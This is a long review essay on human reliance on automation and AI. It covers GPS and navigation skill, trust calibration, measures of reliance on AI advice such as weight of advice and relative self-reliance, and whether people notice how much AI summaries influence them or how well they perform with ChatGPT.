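In a 2019 study, Ishikawa tried to adjust for existing differences in ability. People with more experience using in-car navigation found their way less efficiently and remembered routes less well, independently of their self-reported sense of direction and their score on a mental rotation test. This is better evidence than a raw correlation. But Topete and colleagues note that the navigation test had only three trials, and adjusting for self-reported sense of direction works only as well as people can judge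 their own ability.

Their results are also ambiguous. If lack of practice were harming navigation skill, scores on the campus test should depend mainly on how much people used turn-by-turn directions. Scores correlated more strongly with how much people felt they needed GPS (−0.34) than with how much they used those directions (−0.23). This fits at least as well with reverse causation, in which poor navigators feel they need GPS more. But with only 61 people, the two correlations are too close to tell apart.

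A much larger study, *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024), found no overall link between GPS reliance and navigation skill. It tested about 820 American adults, using almost the same reliance questionnaire as Dahmani and Bohbot and a mobile game in which players studied a map and then steered a boat to a series of checkpoints without it. The result counts against a large, general loss of navigation skill, but GPS may still harm people's ability to learn a place by travelling through it, which this game doesn't test.

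Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?*, asked 108 students to study a building in a street view and then find it on a rotated map. Students who felt more dependent on GPS were no less accurate and no slower. They looked at slightly more points while searching, but this link was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The meta-analysis nevertheless lists this study among five that link GPS use to poorer environmental knowledge, so the evidence is less consistent than that count suggests.

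Another difficulty is that people use GPS for different things. Topete and colleagues found that people most often reported using it to check journey times and traffic, and that they reported using every function less in places they knew well. A driver who leaves GPS on during the commute to watch for traffic jams loses little practice at navigating. In *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a video of a virtual city and then drew a map of it. Those who used GPS more for finding their way felt more dependent on it but drew better maps.

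Other differences between users could hide a harm from GPS. In Morrissey and colleagues' study, people who used GPS for the whole of familiar journeys drove about 8,500 miles a year, compared with 5,500 for people who never used it. The extra driving experience might offset some loss of skill.

Following people over time helps show whether GPS use weakens navigation skill, but only if it is clear which came first. In Dahmani and Bohbot's follow-up, the GPS hours and the changes in maze scores cover the same three years, so some drivers could have begun to struggle first and turned to GPS afterwards. The effect could also run both ways, with unsure drivers using GPS, getting less practice, and becoming less sure.

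### What a decisive study would need

A decisive study would randomly assign drivers to use the same phone app in one of two ways for at least a year. One group would follow spoken turn-by-turn directions, and the other would look at the route on a map beforehand and then drive without directions. Random assignment would deal with reverse causation, because a poor sense of direction couldn't determine a driver's group. New drivers would be the best participants, since most experienced drivers have already used GPS for years. The phones should record how drivers use the app, so that researchers don't have to rely on drivers' memories.

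The study would also have to be much bigger than 13 people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, with the usual two-sided test, each group needs roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² people.

Detecting a modest difference of 0.3 standard deviations would require about 175 people in each group at the final test. If only 26% came back, as in Dahmani and Bohbot's study, each group would need to start with nearly 700.

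Everyone would take the same unaided navigation tests at the start and end, in real streets as well as virtual ones, with enough trials to give a stable score. The researchers should choose one main score in advance. To find out whether people notice a change, they should also ask participants to predict that score just before each test. Each person's unnoticed loss would then be

(change in predicted score) − (change in actual score).

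Suppose a driver predicts 15 out of 20 both times, but their actual score falls from 15 to 11. Their unnoticed loss is 0 − (−4), or 4 points. Someone who improved less than they expected would also have a positive result, so the researchers would first have to check that actual scores had fallen in the turn-by-turn group relative to the map group. They would then compare the two groups' average unnoticed loss, since people in both may misjudge the test for reasons unrelated to GPS. Participants shouldn't see any scores until the study is over, because feedback could alert them to a decline.

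## What does trust calibration measure, and what does it miss?

Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust a machine and how reliable it is. Researchers developed the idea while studying autopilots, ships and factory controls, and they now apply it to AI advice. We can learn a good deal from it about whether people rely on machines sensibly, but much less about whether they know how much of the judging they are doing themselves.

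### From autopilots to AI advice

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. *Use* is when operators choose to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is when they rely on it too much, which can lead them to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is when they reject automation that would have helped. *Abuse* is when designers or managers automate a job without regard for the people left working with the machine.

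In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See attributed misuse and disuse partly to trust that doesn't match a system's capabilities. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities *overtrust* and trust that falls short of them *distrust*. In one of their examples, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

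Lee and See add two properties to calibration because good calibration on average isn't enough. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts a very good note-taking app only slightly more than a terrible one has poor resolution. *Specificity* is how closely trust matches the capability of a system's individual functions, or changes in its capability over time. Suppose an app records 95% of decisions correctly but only 65% of names. A user who trusts it at 80% for everything may be right on average, but trusts it too little on decisions and too much on names.

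Calibration is hard to calculate because researchers usually measure trust with ratings, and there is no obvious way to compare a trust score of 4.4 out of 7 with an accuracy of 50%. Asking people to estimate the system's accuracy solves this problem. Someone who guesses 90% when the true accuracy is 75% is 15 points too high. But that estimate is a belief about reliability, which Lee and See distinguish from trust.

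Other research looked at *complacency*, in which people monitor automation less than they should. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Monitoring can therefore lapse without any change in trust. For example, a pilot may watch the autopilot less when the radio is busy, yet trust it just as much.

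### Attitude and behaviour

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that can lead to reliance, a behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape trust, which shapes the intention to rely on the system, which in turn shapes behaviour. Other factors also affect reliance, so an operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

People's attitudes toward automation can be a poor predictor of how well they monitor it. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the most trusting people caught 53.4% of its failures, while the least trusting caught 18.7%. This is a single result about a general disposition, and trust in a specific machine might predict behaviour better.

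Trust questionnaire scores do seem to predict some behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's subjective reliance on an AI, as measured by a trust questionnaire, and how often they followed its advice. That accounts for about 18% of the variance in how often people followed advice, so researchers who want to know what people did still have to measure their behaviour directly.

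### Measuring reliance

For numerical answers, a common measure is *weight of advice*:

(final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer).

Suppose a shopper guesses that 40% of a camera's buyers would recommend it. An AI says 80%, and the shopper settles on 70%. The weight of advice is (70 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40), or 0.75, which means the shopper moved three quarters of the way to the AI's answer. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The measure is undefined if the first answer equals the advice, and a high weight is a bad sign only if the advice was poor.

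*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures for answers that are either right or wrong. *Relative AI reliance* is the rate at which people who were wrong at first switched to the AI's answer when it was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the rate at which people who were right at first kept their own answer when the AI was wrong.

Suppose someone judges whether 20 hotel reviews are genuine or fake, sees an AI's verdict on each, and answers again.

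| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1 |
| Right | Right | Right | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 2 |

Relative AI reliance is 3 ÷ (3 + 2), or 60%. Relative self-reliance is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. This person ended with 15 right answers, two more than either they or the AI would have got alone.

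Schemmer and colleagues leave the last two rows out of both measures because agreeing with the AI from the start isn't evidence of relying on it. An older approach includes them and measures how often people ended up with the AI's wrong answer, which gives this person an overreliance rate of 3 in 7 (43%) rather than 1 in 5 (20%). Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each approach, so "overreliance" figures from two papers may not be comparable.

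The ten reviews left out as cases of agreement may be the ones this person checked least. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

The two measures also have to be read together. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad, and switches in a random 30% of disagreements, will have a relative AI reliance of about 30% and a relative self-reliance of about 70%. The high self-reliance reflects only a habit of sticking with the first answer. The two measures add up to about 100% for anyone who switches at random, so only a total well above that suggests the person can tell right advice from wrong.

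In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge 16 hotel reviews each, with advice from an AI that was right on half of them. Among people who saw the advice without any explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these people switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of disagreements when it was right and 28% when it was wrong, which is roughly what we would see if they couldn't tell the difference.

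### Explanations, confidence displays and cognitive forcing

The other participants in that experiment also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had counted most towards the AI's verdict. Their relative AI reliance was higher, at 38.9%, while their relative self-reliance was 69.5%, not significantly different from the first group's. Seeing the advice raised their accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, whereas it had lowered the first group's by 1.6. Average trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7, so the trust questionnaire alone would not have shown that the explanations had any effect.

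Later results are less encouraging. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples accepted more correct advice than people who saw explanations without them. But they were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation, by somewhere between 1 and 25 percentage points. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations made people follow advice more, with no detectable difference between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

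Explanations still raised the overall score for appropriate reliance in that experiment by 2 to 4 points. The paper warns against reading this as better discrimination between right and wrong advice, because the score also rises when people follow a mostly correct AI more often. If an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, a person who follows it 5 percentage points more often, regardless of whether it is right, gains four right answers and loses one.

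The most likely reason explanations disappoint is that most don't make an answer easier to check. For example, highlighting the word "luxurious" in a hotel review doesn't prove that the review is fake. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes this argument, and five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants in total, support it. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations in those studies reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Links to sources may work better because they make answers easier to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources discouraged people from accepting the wrong ones.

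The evidence on showing an AI's confidence is mixed. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) cites studies in which a simple confidence indicator may have helped people calibrate their reliance, but Raees and Papangelis list showing uncertainty among the interventions that had no effect. An indicator can only help if the AI is usually right when its stated confidence is high. Confident wording tends to make people rely on an AI more, according to research cited in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026).

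*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people can't accept its advice automatically. For example, the program may delay its advice or require people to commit to an answer before seeing it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that participants in that study often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. A company that wants people to enjoy its product therefore has little reason to adopt them.

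Cognitive forcing is one of the better-supported interventions in Raees and Papangelis's review, but it doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias when 373 people used AI recommendations to judge the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The designs were particularly ineffective for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

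A gentler option is to make warnings more visible. In a pilot study reported in *Mind Over Machine*, Schneider and Kharlamova (2025) made ChatGPT's disclaimer about possible errors more prominent. People took longer to respond and did more to regulate their own work. This suggests that they were monitoring themselves more, but not necessarily that they caught more mistakes.

### When there is no first judgment

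Weight of advice, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance all require a person's answer from before they saw the advice, which researchers often can't record with ambient AI. Suppose an AI review summary implies that 80% of buyers would recommend a camera, and a shopper's only recorded estimate, made after seeing the summary, is 70%. If the shopper would have said 40% without the summary, the weight of advice is 0.75. If they would have said 60%, it is 0.5, and if they would have said 70% anyway, it is 0. The researcher can't tell which is true, and the shopper may not know either.

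Researchers could address this by hiding the summary until the shopper has given a first answer, but requiring that answer is a form of cognitive forcing, which would reduce the overreliance they want to measure. In Ward's search experiments, people who had to write down an answer before using Google ended up less confident in their own knowledge, which suggests the same problem. People may also stick to a first answer because they have committed to it. Two-step experiments therefore probably make people look more independent than they are when they scroll past summaries at home.

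Researchers can avoid asking for a first answer by showing the summary to a random half of shoppers and comparing the two halves. This gives a good estimate of the average influence, but it can't identify which shoppers were swayed. An average shift of 10 points could mean that every shopper moved by 10, or that a quarter of them moved by 40 and the rest didn't move.

Other measures don't need a first answer but are hard to interpret. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* proposes a *dependency ratio*, the AI's score alone divided by the score of the person and AI together. If both scores are 80%, the ratio is 1, which the paper would class as dominated by the AI. Someone who approves every AI answer would get a ratio of 1, but so would someone who corrects five of the AI's errors and introduces five of their own. Di Santi and Florida, who wrote the paper,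 have so far tried the ratio only in a computer simulation.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* explores measures based on how similar a person's text is to the AI's. These measures don't require an earlier draft, but a close match may mean either that the writer copied the AI or that they would have chosen much the same words anyway, especially in something as conventional as a thank-you email.

### Right about the tool, wrong about oneself

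Trust calibration compares a person's trust in a system with the system's reliability. Even with a perfect record of first answers, it would miss unnoticed offloading, because detecting that requires comparing how much judging a person believes they do with how much they actually do. Measuring people's confidence in their own answers doesn't capture this difference either.

A hypothetical insurance clerk handles 200 claims a month, each with an AI summary at the top of the file. Ten of the 200 summaries contain a serious mistake. The clerk has read an independent audit and correctly believes that the summaries are right 95% of the time, so her trust is perfectly calibrated.

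She also believes that she compares about half of the summaries with the original documents. In fact she compares 20 of them, or one in ten. If the mistakes are spread evenly and she catches every one in the files she checks, she will catch one mistake a month, though she thinks she is catching about five. The other nine get through, and her calibration score is still perfect.

Checking one file in ten may be sensible when the tool is this reliable, but the clerk hasn't decided on that rate. If her manager asks whether the summaries need a second reader, she will say that she already checks them.

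This gap can open even if the clerk's trust doesn't increase. She might have checked half the files in her first month, then checked fewer once she also had to answer the office phone. Parasuraman and Manzey link this kind of competition for attention to complacency. Her opinion of the summaries could stay at 95% throughout, while she still believed she was checking half the files.

The standard remedies for poor calibration wouldn't help her much. A new audit would only confirm what she already knows about the tool, and a confidence display might help her choose which files to open without correcting her idea of how many she opens. She could also discount a summary and still be swayed by it, as can happen with Amazon's summaries. To discover her mistake, she would need to compare a count of the files she had checked with an estimate she made before seeing the count.

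## Can people report how much an AI system influenced them?

The insurance clerk's manager would probably start by asking her how much she relies on the AI summaries. Researchers often do the same, because questionnaires are cheap and can cover everyday tasks that nobody could watch. The answers carry some information about an AI's influence, but it is harder to say how much influence people miss, because the few studies that compare people's answers with their behaviour have serious weaknesses.

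### What questionnaires can show

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three tasks they had used it for and said whether they had thought critically during each one. They said yes for 555 of the 936 usable examples, or 59%. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of saying yes.

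The other 381 examples mostly show people offloading knowingly. One person who had ChatGPT make a passage sound more professional said "I just never thought about it" because the task was simple. Any unnoticed offloading would be among the 555 examples where people said they had thought critically, and a survey can't distinguish it from real critical thinking.

Lee and colleagues were aware of part of this problem. People find it hard to observe their own critical thinking, so the researchers asked about actions that show it. Some answers are quite convincing. One nurse described checking a ChatGPT-generated pamphlet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. But the researchers had shown participants examples of critical thinking at the start, such as checking the tone of an email. These examples helped people understand the question, but may also have suggested what to say.

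Participants also rated whether AI had changed the effort that various kinds of thinking took. They reported less effort in most cases, from 55% for evaluating quality to 79% for organising and summarising ideas. Lee and colleagues point out that people who reported less effort might have thought just as critically with the AI's support, handed the critical thinking to the AI, or done less of it altogether. They might also have meant that the task as a whole was easier.

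Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students rated their agreement with statements about their AI use and thinking habits. Students who reported more routine AI use also described themselves as less reflective. The standardised coefficient was −0.66, so a student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average would score about 0.66 standard deviations below average on reflection. The coefficients were −0.41 for critical thinking and −0.21 for the need to understand why something works.

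A student gets a low reflection score only by saying that they don't reflect much. A student who had stopped reflecting without noticing would give the same answers as before. If AI use affected every student this way, the survey would show no link between AI use and reflection, however large the loss. The strong link that Choudhuri and colleagues found must come from differences that students can notice in themselves.

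It also doesn't show that AI use caused those differences. Students who dislike puzzling over problems have a reason to use AI, just as poor navigators have a reason to use GPS. Choudhuri and colleagues assumed in their statistical model that AI use affects reflection, but the same answers would fit a model in which reflection affects AI use. They acknowledge that a survey taken at one time can show only association.

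The same caution applies to Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025), a widely cited study that treats cognitive offloading as the link between AI use and weaker critical thinking. According to a blog post, Actionable Futurist's *AI Is Thinking For Our Kids* (2026), the study covered 666 people, and those who used AI more often scored lower on critical thinking. People over 46 relied on AI less and scored higher, while those aged 17 to 25 relied on it more and scored lower. Age could therefore explain part of the correlation, because a 50-year-old has had decades more practice at weighing arguments than a 20-year-old, regardless of AI use.

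To check answers like these, researchers have to compare them with what the same people did.

### Which source moved the shopper?

Wang and colleagues made this comparison in their experiment on Amazon's review summaries. They asked 278 people to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some bin bags. Participants used five-point scales to rate how they felt about each product and how likely they were to buy it. They did this after seeing the product page, again after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other source. The researchers edited the real summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each.

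They calculated each source's influence as

(rating after the source − rating before it) × direction,

where direction is +1 for a positive source and −1 for a negative one. Suppose a shopper rates the camera 4, reads a negative summary, and drops to 2. The summary's influence is (2 − 4) × −1, or 2 points. If positive reviews then raise the rating to 3, their influence is 1 point, so the summary moved this shopper more. On average, summaries moved people's feelings about a product by 0.64 points in the expected direction, and their likelihood of buying it by 0.61.

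After each product, participants ranked the product description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. They put the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but Wang and colleagues report that the summary had influenced them more than the reviews in 27–28% of cases. This gap is the main evidence for what they call unrecognised reliance.

For likelihood of buying, they break the cases down like this:

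| | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Ranking matched the stronger source | 67.4% |
| Ranked the reviews higher, but the summary was stronger | 27.8% |
| Ranked the summary higher, but the reviews were stronger | 4.8% |

These shares add up to 100%, with no separate share for ties, but there must have been some ties. When the summary and reviews agreed with each other, 59.7% of buying ratings didn't change after the summary and 44.6% didn't change after the reviews. Those figures add up to 104.3%, so in at least 4.3% of these cases neither source changed the rating. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they dropped the ties or counted them towards one of the sources.

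The total of 27–28% also looks wrong because it seems to leave out the cases that people got right. If participants ranked the summary higher in 15.6% of cases and were mistaken in 4.8%, they were right in 10.8%. Adding the 27.8% where they missed the summary's influence brings the total to 38.6%. Unless the percentages refer to different sets of cases, the summary was the stronger influence about two and a half times as often as people ranked it higher.

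That makes the underestimation look worse, but the same figures also suggest that many participants may simply have been expressing a general opinion about reviews and AI. One wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Participants were wrong about a third of the time when they ranked the reviews higher (27.8 ÷ 84.4) and almost as often when they ranked the summary higher (4.8 ÷ 15.6, or 31%). Always ranking the reviews higher would have matched the stronger source in 61.4% of cases, compared with the participants' 67.4%. Their rankings did contain some information about what had influenced them on a particular product, but the correlations between rank and influence were weak, with magnitudes between 0.22 and 0.25.

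Ranking a source as helpful is also different from saying that it changed your mind. A shopper may know that the summary put them off a camera and still rank the reviews as more helpful because they explained the camera's faults.

The order of the sources matters too. If a positive summary raises a rating from 3 to 5, equally positive reviews read afterward can't raise it further, so their influence under the formula is zero. But the shopper might reasonably say that the reviews helped most, because they confirmed the summary's claims.

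Wang and colleagues planned their main analyses in advance but not this one, which they describe as exploratory. Every participant saw the summary, so the experiment can't show what people would have thought of the products without it. It gives good reason to suspect that people underestimate how much AI summaries influence them, but not a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

### A useful template with doubtful numbers

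Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, asked students about influence more directly. Ren randomly divided 342 Chinese undergraduates into three equal groups and gave them 24 multiple-choice problems in reasoning, reading data and judging the credibility of claims. One group worked alone. The other two answered each problem, discussed it with ChatGPT for up to three turns, and then gave a final answer. Before finalising each answer, one of these two groups also responded to reflection prompts, such as what would make them reject ChatGPT's recommendation.

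Ren defined *behavioural reliance* as

(problems where the final answer matched ChatGPT's last recommendation) ÷ (all problems).

After each problem, students also rated four statements from 1 to 7, such as "The AI advice influenced my final answer". Each student's average rating was their *perceived reliance*. Students reported a good deal of influence, averaging 5.23 in the ordinary ChatGPT group and 4.89 in the reflection group.

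A proportion and a seven-point rating have different units, so Ren standardised both. To standardise a score, researchers subtract the average across all the students and divide by the standard deviation. The *signed discrepancy* is then

(standardised perceived reliance) − (standardised behavioural reliance).

A student who is half a standard deviation above average in behaviour but exactly average in perception gets −0.5. Ren reports averages of −0.22 for the ordinary ChatGPT group and −0.02 for the reflection group. The interpretation is that ordinary users tended to underestimate their reliance, and that reflection nearly removed this underestimation.

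Standardised scores can't support that interpretation. If everyone in a class guessed their own height 10 centimetres too low, subtracting the average guess from each guess and the average height from each height would remove the error. Similarly, Ren's discrepancies must average zero across the two ChatGPT groups, even if every student greatly underestimated their reliance. The scores can show that one group reported less reliance than the other, relative to its behaviour, but not which group's reports were accurate.

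The reported average discrepancies are also impossible under this formula. It makes the overall average zero, so the averages of the two groups of 114 must cancel out, but −0.22 and −0.02 don't. Ren's group averages for perceived and behavioural reliance imply discrepancies of about −0.12 and +0.12.

The spread of the discrepancies is also odd. The variance of the difference between two standardised scores is 2 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is their correlation. Ren reports a standard deviation of about 0.7 in each group, which implies a correlation of about 0.75 between perceived and behavioural reliance. But Ren describes the two as only weakly aligned in the ordinary group.

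A more basic problem is that the behavioural reliance figures don't fit the other results. ChatGPT was right on 66.3% of problems, so for 1,000 answers from the ordinary ChatGPT group, it would have given right advice for 663 and wrong advice for 337. Students accepted 62.4% of the wrong advice, so they would have accepted it in about 210 cases and rejected it in the other 127.

These students got 72.4% of their final answers right, or 724 in 1,000. At most 127 of those could have come from rejecting wrong advice, so in at least 597 the students agreed with ChatGPT when it was right. Adding the 210 cases where they agreed with wrong advice gives at least 807 agreements in 1,000, or 81%. The agreement rate would be 87% if students accepted all of the right advice, so it must lie between 81% and 87%, but Ren reports 59%.

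| | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| ChatGPT recommendations that were right | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 62.4% | 39.7% |
| Agreement these figures imply | 81–87% | 68–80% |
| Agreement reported | 59% | 47% |
| Reported rate of changing answers to ChatGPT's | 58.6% | 46.8% |

Some of these figures are averages across students, so the calculation could be slightly off, but not by 20 percentage points. In the last two rows of the table, the reported agreement rates are almost identical to the rates at which students changed their answers to match ChatGPT's, so Ren may have used the wrong variable.

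If so, the wrong variable was arguably better, because it leaves out students who agreed with ChatGPT from the start. If such a student says the advice had little influence, Ren's formula would treat that accurate report as a sign of underestimation.

The finding that reflection reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 62.4% to 39.7% doesn't depend on the discrepancy scores, and it would be important because Ren assigned the groups at random. But it comes from the same dataset, and the errors elsewhere are a reason not to rely on it until someone has checked the raw data, which Ren offers to share.

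The design is still worth copying because it records a first answer, the AI's advice, a final answer and the student's own account of the influence, all from the same person on the same problem. One of Ren's four statements was "I would probably have answered differently without the AI advice". Researchers could easily turn it into a yes-or-no question, which would put reported and measured influence in the same units without standardising. If a student changed 9 of 24 answers to match the AI's but said yes only 5 times, they would have missed its influence on at least 4 problems.

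Even this version would probably overstate how aware people are of ambient AI's influence on them, because students who have just committed to answer C can remember it when they switch to B.

### Why people think they want help

People may also be wrong about why they want an AI's help. This matters to designers of email programs that offer to draft a reply without being asked, because they have to decide when the offer should appear. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of imaginary work emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help with. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine.

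Across 750 choices, people preferred help with emails that took more effort to answer. Preference had a correlation of 0.60 with effort and about zero with urgency. Yet when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first.

People thought urgency and effort mattered about equally (their average ranks were 2.06 and 2.18). They were wrong about urgency but had a fairly good idea that effort mattered, so Lai and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a complete inversion of people's preferences.

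The mistake also had little practical effect. A rule that followed the rankings by giving most weight to urgency correctly predicted 57.7% of choices. A rule with weights based on people's choices correctly predicted 61.3%. The difference is about 27 choices out of 750, and the second rule had an advantage because its weights came from choices in the same study.

Participants also explained their choices as they made them and again at the end. They mentioned urgency in 20% of the immediate explanations and 66% of the final ones, which Lai and colleagues take as a sign that people rebuilt their reasons afterwards. But the final explanations averaged 2.8 themes each, compared with about 1 for the immediate ones. As a share of all themes mentioned, urgency rose only from about 20% to 24%.

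The remaining result resembles Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment: people gave a sensible reason for their choices, but it didn't predict what they chose. They may have found it more comfortable to cite a deadline than to say they didn't want to write the email. However, the study tested why people want AI help, and nobody in it received any. It gives us a reason to doubt people's explanations, but doesn't show whether they would recognise a draft's influence after reading it.

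### Randomise whether the AI appears

In a better test, researchers would randomly assign who sees the AI, then ask participants to estimate its influence in the same units used to measure it.

Suppose 400 shoppers look at a camera's product page and say, from 0 to 100, how likely they are to buy the camera. Half of them, chosen at random, see a positive AI summary above the reviews, and the other half see the same page without it. Afterwards, the shoppers who saw the summary are asked what number they would have given without it.

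| | Average |
|---|---|
| Rating with the summary | 64 |
| Rating without the summary | 52 |
| What shoppers who saw the summary think they would have said without it | 60 |

The summary's actual influence is 64 − 52, or 12 points. Its perceived influence is 64 − 60, or 4 points. On average, these shoppers don't notice 8 of the 12 points.

The rating with the summary cancels out of this comparison, so the gap is simply

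(average rating without the summary) − (average guess about that rating),

or 52 − 60 = −8. If individual ratings and guesses both had a standard deviation of 20, the margin of error with 200 people in each group would be about 4 points either way. The gap would be clearly different from zero, though its exact size would be uncertain. Unlike Ren's discrepancy score, it can show that a whole group underestimates the AI, because nobody has subtracted the group's average error.

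A weakness of the question is that people who have just answered 64 may start from that number and adjust too little, whatever influenced them. The researchers could check this by giving another group of shoppers a summary written by a person and labelled as such. If those shoppers also missed 8 points, the problem would not be specific to AI.

Researchers could also describe the experiment to people who hadn't taken part and ask them how much the summary would change a typical shopper's rating. If they also said 4 points, the shoppers' answers might reflect a general belief about summaries rather than any memory of their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson made the same comparison between participants and outsiders.

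To identify which shoppers misjudged the summary's influence on them, researchers would need each person to rate many products, with summaries on a random half of them. But people who notice that only some products have summaries may guess what the study is about and start watching for the summaries' effects, so researchers should ask about influence only after the last product. They should also include negative summaries and reverse the sign of their effects, as Wang and colleagues did, so that the positive and negative effects don't cancel out.

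The researchers could use the same design to measure offloading rather than influence by counting how many reviews people open. Suppose shoppers open an average of six reviews without the summary and two with it, and those who saw the summary think they would have opened three without it. The summary has then replaced reading four reviews on average, but the shoppers are aware of only one of those four.

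## Do people know how well they perform when AI helps?

People's claims about how an AI influenced them are hard to check, because nobody knows what they would have decided without it. Their guesses about how well they did are easier to check, because a researcher can compare a guess of 17 right answers out of 20 with the actual score. People who use AI usually guess too high, but so do many people who work alone. Someone can also overrate their score while knowing that the AI did most of the work.

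### Bias and sensitivity

*Bias* is a person's estimated score minus their actual score. Someone who thinks they got 17 right but got 13 has a bias of 4 points. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how much surer a person feels of their right answers than their wrong ones. A student who correctly says she got three out of five, but has no idea which three, has no bias and no sensitivity.

A common measure of sensitivity is the *area under the type 2 curve*. A type 1 judgment is the answer to a question, and a type 2 judgment is a judgment about that answer, such as "I'm 80% sure". Suppose someone answers five questions and rates their confidence in each:

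| Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Right | 90 |
| Right | 80 |
| Wrong | 70 |
| Right | 60 |
| Wrong | 50 |

To draw the curve, a researcher sets a confidence cutoff and counts the answers above it. A cutoff of 75 has two of the three right answers above it and neither of the wrong ones. Lowering the cutoff to 65 adds one wrong answer. Each cutoff gives a point on a graph, with the share of wrong answers above the cutoff along the bottom and the share of right answers above it up the side. The measure is the area under the line that joins the points.

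An easier way to get the same number is to pair every right answer with every wrong one and find the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. Here, that is true of five of the six pairs, and the exception is the right answer at 60 paired with the wrong answer at 70, so the area is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. A perfect score is 1, and random confidence ratings would average 0.5. If this person added 10 points to every rating, they would be more overconfident, but the area would still be 0.83.

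Researchers also use the term *confidence calibration*. Koch (2026) explains in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that people with perfect calibration are right about 70% of the time when they say they are 70% sure.

### Law school problems with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) in a window beside the problems. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one prompt per problem. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right. A second study added a group who worked without AI.

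| | People | Actual score | Estimated score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

In Study 2, people with ChatGPT scored 3.6 points higher than people without it, but both groups overestimated their performance by almost exactly the same amount. Both were also similarly poor at judging their own answers, with an average area for sensitivity of 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without.

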